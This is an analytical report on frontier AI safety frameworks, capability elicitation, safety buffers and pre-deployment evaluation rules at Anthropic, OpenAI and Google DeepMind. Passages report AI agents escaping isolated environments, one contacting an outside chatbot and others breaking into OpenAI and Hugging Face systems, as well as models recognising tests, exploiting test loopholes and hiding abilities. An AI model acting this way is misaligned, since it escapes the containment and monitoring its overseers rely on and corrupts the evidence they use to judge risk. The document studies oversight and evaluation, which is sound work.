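Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely but could not share most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its rivals.

Publishing a company's research methods could speed up its competitors and give everyone less warning, but redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the findings that matter most. METR at least kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

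The missing information mattered for one of Anthropic's own thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule, which took effect in July. A model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the faster progress to AI.

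In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but put the effect below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

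In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, reads the published evidence as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

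The interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most need to know when an estimate is so close to a threshold. The public learned of it in November, two to three months after the report. At the current pace, that delay is more than half a doubling. A review before internal use would do little to help outsiders if its results took as long to reach them.

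Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that transparency alone is no longer sufficient, and asks governments to play a more substantial role.

### Whether slow adoption gives society more time

If most people use only a fraction of what models can do, the effects of a new ability should arrive more slowly than test scores suggest, and low adoption would act as an extra safety buffer. This argument is good for harms that occur only when many people use the ability, but very poor for harms that a few users can cause.

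| Harm | Who has to use the ability | Time gained from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Many employers | Substantial, while use stays low |
| Ordinary online fraud | Many criminals, each doing limited damage | Some |
| A major cyberattack or a biological attack | One capable person or group | Little |
| AI speeding up AI research | A few developers | Almost none |

The argument is strongest for job losses, because employers have to buy the tools, trust them and reorganise work around them, and officials can track this in surveys and employment figures. But unused ability builds up in the meantime. If a new product made that ability easy to use, employers could adopt several years of progress at once, and the disruption would come faster than the technology had advanced.

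Low adoption may do little to prevent misuse, as an invented example shows. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2026. Suppose one in 100 million would both want a model's help with a serious attack and know how to get it. The expected number of such people would be eight, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%. If slow adoption made them seven times rarer, the expected number would fall to 1.1, but the chance of at least one would still be 68%. By contrast, the same reduction would remove six-sevenths of any harm that grows in proportion to use.

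Even this is probably too optimistic, because an attacker has a strong reason to find uses that the typical subscriber never tries. Other obstacles, such as the materials and laboratory skills needed for a biological attack, may still protect people, but they don't depend on how many offices have adopted chatbots.

Slow adoption can even make cyberattacks more dangerous, because defenders need to adopt AI too. A hospital that uses AI as little as a typical subscriber may face an attacker who uses it as much as an expert. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview to a selected group of them first, but this helped only the organisations with access and the people who relied on their software.

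AI developers use their own models for research and adopt them quickly. OpenAI's employees used its models far more intensively than its customers did, and METR thinks AI is already responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Slow adoption by the public barely delays AI's effect on research. Faster research also shortens the doubling time for every other ability, so workers and employers may lose some of the time that slow adoption gives them.

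## Safety buffers in company frameworks

The most direct way to handle capabilities that tests miss is to act early, while even an underestimated model is still below the dangerous level. Company frameworks do this by adding a buffer to the if-then rule. When a model's score on a proxy test comes within the buffer of the threshold, the developer must get the required safeguards ready before a model crosses it. The buffer has to be large enough to cover both what the last test missed and any growth in capability before the next one.

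### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy called for tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The tests included a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed should have been safe even with six times as much effective compute.

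Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the training methods use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective July) gives an example in which three times as much computing and three times better algorithms make a ninefold increase. If that increase took a year, the fourfold interval would last about seven and a half months, so the three-month rule would apply first. The sixfold buffer would last just under ten months.

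Anthropic had trouble keeping to these rules. It reviewed the policy's first year in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late because the testers were improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods couldn't predict with confidence how far away a threshold was. It relied on rough predictions and considered the risk minimal, because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

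So Anthropic used the assumption of smooth progress to justify going without a measured buffer. The techniques missing from its tests could also have made a large difference. In Davidson and colleagues' review, step-by-step prompting alone often produced a gain larger than the whole buffer, though the gain was much smaller with later models. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had missed much.

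The October 2024 version extended the interval from three months to six so that testers wouldn't rush. Under the warning-time formula, this can reduce the warning by up to three months. If capability doubles every seven months, careful testers would have to find about 35% more ability than rushed ones to make up for the lost time, which seems achievable given how much one prompt can change a score. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, they would have to find almost 80% more.

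| Version | When to test | Buffer | Allowance for later elicitation | If Anthropic can't rule a threshold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute | The buffer and the three-monthly tests | Put the next level's protections in place, or pause |
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements in elicitation | Rough predictions | Informal forecasts up to the next round of tests | Act as if the model had crossed |
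| 3.4, July 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, with extra updates on individual models | No figure in the table of thresholds | A matter for the company's risk analysis | Argue that the risk is acceptable, with no unconditional duty to pause |

The 2024 rule on uncertainty probably protected better against a hidden gap than the sixfold buffer did, because Anthropic could apply it without knowing the size of the gap. Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections even though it hadn't established that the model needed them.

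The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

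### How a sixfold buffer compares with measured gains

Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review had gains above 5, and some were above 20. If those gains and the buffer were in the same units, the buffer would be wide enough as long as:

growth since the last test × gain from later elicitation ≤ 6

Only the part of the gain that the testers hadn't already obtained counts. This table uses Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year:

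| Time since the last test | Growth in effective compute | Largest later gain that a sixfold buffer covers | Buffer needed for a gain of 5 | Buffer needed for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 35 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2 | 15 | 60 |

The sixfold buffer covers a fivefold gain for a model that gets no further training. If training continues, the buffer covers that gain for only about a month. It does not cover a twentyfold gain, even without further training. Covering a twentyfold gain with tests every six months would take a sixtyfold buffer, equal to about 22 months of progress.

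These cases are demanding because a competent developer will already have used many of the techniques. After OpenAI had finished post-training GPT-4, METR's work on the model added the equivalent of roughly twice the training compute, and a little over four times at the top of the range. A sixfold buffer would have covered either figure for the finished model, but for a model still in training, even the lower figure would have used up the buffer in six months.

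Faster progress is a more basic problem. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and the buffer would run out before the next test even if the last test had missed nothing.

However, the units may not match, because a compute-equivalent gain applies to a particular test, while effective compute is meant to describe the whole model. Training a model to use tools helped greatly in mathematics and not at all in translation, so no single number describes its effect. Nobody has published comparable gains for most dangerous abilities, which are what matter here.

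Whether a new training method triggers a test also depends on how the developer measures effective compute. If the method counts as better algorithms, a gain of 5 raises effective compute past the fourfold mark and triggers a new test. If the developer estimates effective compute from pretraining loss, the method may barely change the estimate. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 would have been missed this way, and only the calendar rule would have led to another test.

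### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept some commitments that apply if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

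The difference between the two lists is clearest for models that could replace a world-leading specialist in designing new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards and security strong enough to stop even well-funded teams. For its own part, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. For simpler weapons, it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but does not guarantee it.

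Critics see the change as a broken promise. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision. If every company waits for the others to stop, none will. A promise that depends on rivals cooperating is least likely to apply when competition is most intense.

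Anthropic's argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. Within months, a downloadable model matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, so a company that paused for a year would delay the danger by much less than a year. But OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released a leading model in September. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a few weeks, which might be enough time to repeat the tests with better elicitation.

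The change also alters a buffer's purpose. Under the old policy, an early alarm gave Anthropic time to finish its safeguards before it had to stop. Now it mainly gives the company time to make its case. That could make Anthropic more willing to admit that a model is near a threshold, since the admission has milder consequences, but it also means that an accurate warning may not change what the company does.

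### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an alert threshold below each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The buffer between the two levels must therefore be at least as wide as the progress expected from one assessment to the next. If assessments were six months apart and capability doubled every 3.6 months, the buffer would need to be at least 1.7 doublings, plus any allowance for hidden ability.

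The definition specifies the buffer's purpose but not its size, which the company chooses. If faster progress reduces the warning time, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold to restore it.

To account for hidden ability, the testers try to add the tools, scaffolds and running time that fit each threat, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the model itself. The framework acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than the testers do, and calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because the company doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into elicitation there than it does itself. The company can therefore use its models' effect on its own research as evidence. This is sensible because its entire research staff in effect does elicitation, but there is no equivalent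 for biological weapons.

The buffer's weak point is the response to an alert, when Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold. Sometimes that will be right, because the threshold can be set too low, but the decision depends largely on the same kinds of evidence whose errors the buffer is meant to cover. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the update overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

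### OpenAI's two levels and the case of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but gives no numerical buffer in its main text. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. High therefore serves as an early warning for Critical. For self-improvement, the framework says OpenAI should have made significant progress on the investments needed for Critical by the time a model reaches High.

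OpenAI gives testers good instructions on elicitation. It asks them to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters, testers should also fine-tune it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability and says it accounts for this uncertainty.

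But the framework doesn't specify how much to add to the lower bound. If a model's scores stay below levels fixed in advance, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High level, the resulting model also ordinarily needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Many of the gains in Davidson and colleagues' review came from this kind of cheap further training, so OpenAI would need to actively look for such a reason.

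Safeguards have a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on this version, says the new structure is more sensible than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards give little detail on how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The post argues that this makes the framework a weak commitment.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule for the first time. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical hacking ability. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

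By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a complete attack that ran commands on the computer. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench. Some of the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did far better than Sol on that test. The company judged its new safeguards sufficient, and Fortune (2026) reported within about a week that the release had begun.

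Two parts of the framework worked. The High level gave OpenAI about six months' notice, since the company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February. OpenAI also acted on doubt about the Critical level, without waiting for proof. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it didn't. It set new security requirements, tested them and approved the release within 25 days of its first warning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The safeguards may have been good enough, but nobody outside the company could compare them with a Critical standard written in advance.

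### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that still included the promise to pause. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%.

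METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to elicit models' full capabilities during testing, so as not to underestimate them, among the elements that companies' policies share. Stelling and colleagues' results suggest that companies do much less to turn that intention into a margin of safety. The researchers argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part of their assessment that covers setting thresholds, the median score was 17%, and even the combined best practices scored only 39%, the lowest figure for any of the four parts.

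Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A buffer can't help with such risks, because a company can set an early warning threshold only for a risk it has thought to measure.

The scores describe companies' written policies, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires. Some of the low scores are for management structures that have little to do with hidden ability. The more relevant criticism is that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to predict how a company will respond to a warning. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, stays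 more protective than that developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do.

### What a wide buffer costs

Companies could widen their safety buffers in case hidden gaps are large, but responding to each alarm takes money, computing and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

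Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It first offered the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find flaws in their own systems. These burdens came from an alarm that OpenAI considered correct. A false alarm could burden users as much without preventing any harm.

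Wide buffers make false alarms much more common. With the sixtyfold buffer in the earlier example, the alarm would sound about 22 months before the threshold. Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within five months, so a company releasing models at that rate could have to treat about a dozen models as dangerous before one was. Staff and customers would learn to ignore the alarm, and competitors with narrower buffers would gain an advantage.

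A company can reduce these drawbacks by making the first response undemanding. An early alarm might require only better elicitation and preparatory security work, while restrictions on use wait for a later one. Google DeepMind's framework moves in this direction by adding Tracked Capability Levels, which apply proportionate safeguards to significant risks below the critical level. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

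A company can also redefine a threshold that it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's threshold for AI research originally referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic specified the rate of progress and said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the company notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress, so the reading it chose is probably harder to meet. Four months later, its private central estimate for the speed-up was just below two.

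Anthropic may have been stating what it had always meant, and its public log lets outsiders see the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell this from a reasonable correction. The timing of a change can help outsiders judge it, because a company that adjusts its buffer before testing a model has less opportunity to fit the rule to the result than one that makes the change after a model has triggered the buffer.

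## Evaluation before deployment as a precaution

A safety buffer works only if somebody tests the model, and release is often the last point at which a bad test result can make much difference. Before release, the developer can add safeguards, limit access or decide not to offer the model. After release, it may have to withdraw the model from millions of users, and it can't recall any parameters it has published.

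Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The main reason to require such tests is that a model may have abilities its developer overlooked. Testers may overlook them too, which is the main reason to doubt a clean result.

### The case for testing first

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise without warning and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. Like Ganguli and colleagues, they point out that individual skills can improve suddenly and that nobody can test a model on every task. People also keep finding ways to get more out of released models, such as step-by-step prompting, which the paper gives as an example of "capabilities overhang".

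Many AI rules at the time covered particular uses, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. If nobody knows what a model can do, regulators can't tell in advance which users to watch, and the person who discovers a dangerous ability may be a criminal with no connection to a regulated industry. Correcting a regulatory gap after release is hard because copies of a model can spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

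Anderljung and colleagues therefore want rules to cover models that could have dangerous abilities, as well as those known to have them. They propose risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and a new assessment whenever someone learns something significant about a released model. They also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations, though they consider the practices for doing so undeveloped. That suggestion would have applied directly to the jump in exploit development ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

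*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out when developers should test their models. Before a large training run, they would check earlier models and small experimental ones for warning signs. They would test at regular intervals during the run and pause it if the results were worrying enough. Before release, they would assess the finished model, perhaps for a minimum period set by regulation, and then widen access gradually while they kept testing. Tests could also be required before internal use, for instance as a coding assistant for the company's own researchers.

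Shevlane and colleagues propose a cautious rule of thumb for interpreting the results. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. To apply this rule, developers have to know what those abilities are. Shevlane and colleagues want testers to bring out latent abilities through prompting and fine-tuning, but they list capability overhang among the limits of their scheme. They also warn that companies may trust a clean result too much and so release a dangerous model.

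### What a clean result can establish

A test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely show that it doesn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. About two months later, Google's Project Naptime reported that the same model, using the project's new scaffold, exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

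Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance. That seems too strong for tasks where testers have good demonstrations, since fine-tuning on a handful of them was often enough to recover abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained models to hide unless given a password. But Barnett and Thiergart are right that fine-tuning can't be relied on for attacks no human has thought of, because nobody has demonstrations of them.

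A clean result is more useful for judging the risk of misuse than the risk that a misaligned model will act on its own. For misuse, testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, much as Redwood Research argued. For a misaligned model, they have to be better than the model itself at using its abilities, which is much harder.

Testing each part of a dangerous task separately can still miss a dangerous capability. A model might narrowly fail every part and look safe, then learn what it was missing from examples it encounters while working.

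Testing has also become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk.

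The evaluation gap is broader than the elicitation gap and can include both overestimates and underestimates of how well models perform. For instance, METR's time horizons probably overstate how well models do in ordinary office work. An overestimate might lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards, while an elicitation failure might lead it to leave out safeguards it needs.

### One ambiguous result under two rules

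How much a clean evaluation result should count depends on whether a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous or, under a stricter rule, must hold the model back until someone shows that it is safe enough.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could carry out a serious attack on a business network. Testers let it try a simulated attack 20 times. It never finishes, but it reaches the last stage twice.

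Luck could explain some of this. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts about once in 20 such tests. Elicitation is the larger doubt. Say the company's experts thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance the model had the ability, and that tests of this quality would reveal such an ability 60% of the time. The chance that the model has it despite the clean result is:

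(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

If the tests were good enough to reveal the ability 95% of the time, the chance would be only 2%. Both figures ignore the two near misses, which ought to raise them somewhat. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two rules treat the same result:

| | Tests reveal the ability 60% of the time | Tests reveal the ability 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
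| Remaining chance that the model has the ability | 15% | 2% |
| Release unless danger is shown | Release | Release |
| Hold unless the chance is below 5% | Hold | Release |

Under the permissive rule, the company never has to find out how good its tests are, and it gains from weak ones because they are less likely to find anything. Under the strict rule, the company can release the model only if its tests would reveal the ability at least 88% of the time, so it has a reason to pay for better testing. If a second team were as good as the first and its mistakes were independent, another clean result would cut the chance that the model has the ability from 15% to about 6%, which is still slightly too high for release under the strict rule.

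Under the strict rule, a company would hold back a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, even though 85% of such models would be harmless. If the company weighs only expected losses, the delay is worthwhile when releasing a dangerous model would be at least about six times as bad as delaying a harmless one. At a 2% chance, it would have to be about 47 times as bad. A catastrophic attack could easily exceed either threshold, but ordinary fraud might not.

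The strict rule is also impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because nobody can rule out dangerous abilities that people haven't thought of. A workable version has to specify the dangers and how much confidence is enough. Someone also has to estimate how often the tests would miss a real ability, and Bova and colleagues found that published evaluations didn't contain enough information to do this.

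Companies have often taken a third course, releasing the model with the safeguards that a dangerous one would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, several did this in 2025 after testing couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was similarly assuming its new models could pose a high risk. This is a sensible compromise when a test is inconclusive, though the company has to show that its safeguards work. It doesn't work for models with published parameters, because users can remove the safeguards.

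### What the law requires

Governments have mostly chosen to make developers look for danger and disclose what they find. None of the rules in this table makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model:

| Rule or body | Does it require tests? | Before what step? | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign it | Release in the EU, with lighter tests during development | Not in advance, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
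| California's SB 53 | Only through the developer's own safety framework | Public report due by release | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly through the developer's own safety framework | Whatever step the framework names | No, but the state can impose fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar, plus independent audits from 2028 | Audits are annual, not tied to releases | No approval step |
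| UK AI Security Institute | No, developers take part voluntarily | Often before release | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, under its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Before and after release | Not under those agreements |

The EU code addresses hidden capabilities most directly. Signatories must guard against sandbagging and use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolds and more running time. Their testers should match what the relevant attackers could do. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements. The code doesn't set the size of this margin, a weakness it shares with the companies' own buffers.

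It also provides for repeat assessments. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is reasonable for a routine check, but the Naptime scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score in about two months. A developer therefore also needs to retest when somebody publishes a much better method.

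Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI. The Commission can act only once it has grounds for concern, so a company that missed an ability in its tests would probably release the model before any official intervened.

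California's law specifies less about the tests. According to TensorFeed, a technology site, the report that a large developer publishes before deployment must include the model's intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The developer must also follow its published safety framework, so any promise to test in that framework is enforceable. A cautious company that commits to specific tests therefore has more ways to break the law than one whose framework is vague. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

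OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU and Californian rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The fine is small for the companies the law covers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

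Illinois adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company's testers routinely stop too early, which no single model report would reveal. But leading companies release new models every few months, so an annual audit can't check each release.

Government testers work faster but depend on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body, not a regulator, and it could test Mythos Preview early only because Anthropic gave it access. Government testers don't need permission to test a model with downloadable parameters, but by then anyone else can download it too. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to strengthen the public institutions that run pre-deployment evaluations.

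### Precursor abilities and tripwires

Developers can test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, they assume they can safely keep training until the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model acquires both between tests. Or the dangerous ability may appear without the precursor appearing first, for instance because one improvement produces both. A new elicitation method could have the same effect on a model that has already been trained.

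The first failure occurs when the buffer is too small for the testing interval, and more frequent tests can reduce it. The second is worse because no testing schedule can fix it. A precursor is most reliable when the dangerous task can't be done without it. If every route to a working exploit requires triggering a software flaw, a model that truly can't trigger one can't write the exploit. But if the precursor is only a skill that people usually learn first, a model trained differently may gain the dangerous ability without it.

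Testers are also less likely to miss a precursor than the full dangerous ability, because the precursor is easier and they can usually find demonstrations for it. A thorough search that finds no necessary precursor can therefore be better evidence of safety than a failed attempt at the full dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart give this advantage too little weight, though it doesn't help with many of today's leading models, which already have the precursors.

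A tripwire is a result or event that triggers a response fixed in advance. It leaves a company less room to explain away an unwelcome result, but it works only if the response is fast. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI didn't stop the job for two and a half hours. It now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

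### Reviews before internal use

Rules that apply only at release can miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. Good elicitation requires reducing safeguards, but doing so also made the test more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that evaluations could themselves cause harm.

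The main model involved was a research model OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a law requiring tests only before release would never have applied to it.

In November, OpenAI set out a system that starts earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

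| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | OpenAI tests the isolation continually by having its strongest models try to break out |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of past coding sessions |
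| External deployment | The public's tasks and tools | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

This order makes sense if tests can't rule out hidden ability. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring while it knows least about the model, and gives the model more access as evidence grows. The review before internal use matters most, because a model that can reach source code and company systems could do serious damage without being released. The checks at that point focus on behaviour, such as whether the model evades security restrictions. They may not reveal an ability the model has had no reason to use, so OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its frontier models.

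OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has passed. The safety and security committee of its nonprofit foundation oversees these decisions and can halt a release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that four external groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

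### Whether wide use is a better test

Some abilities become apparent only when many people use a model. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. On this view, wide deployment is the most effective test, and holding a model back for more testing delays it.

If an ability shows up in one conversation in 100,000, testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while users who hold a million conversations are almost certain to see it. Even a skilled testing team can't match that if it is small, unless it already has some idea of what to look for.

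But a user who discovers an ability may not tell anyone. Someone who finds a better way to write poetry will probably share it, while a criminal who finds a better way to break into banks won't. The public therefore learns quickly about abilities that ordinary people enjoy using, and more slowly about those that safety thresholds cover. The developer benefits from wide use only if it monitors the model closely enough to notice what users have found, and can still restrict or withdraw the model.

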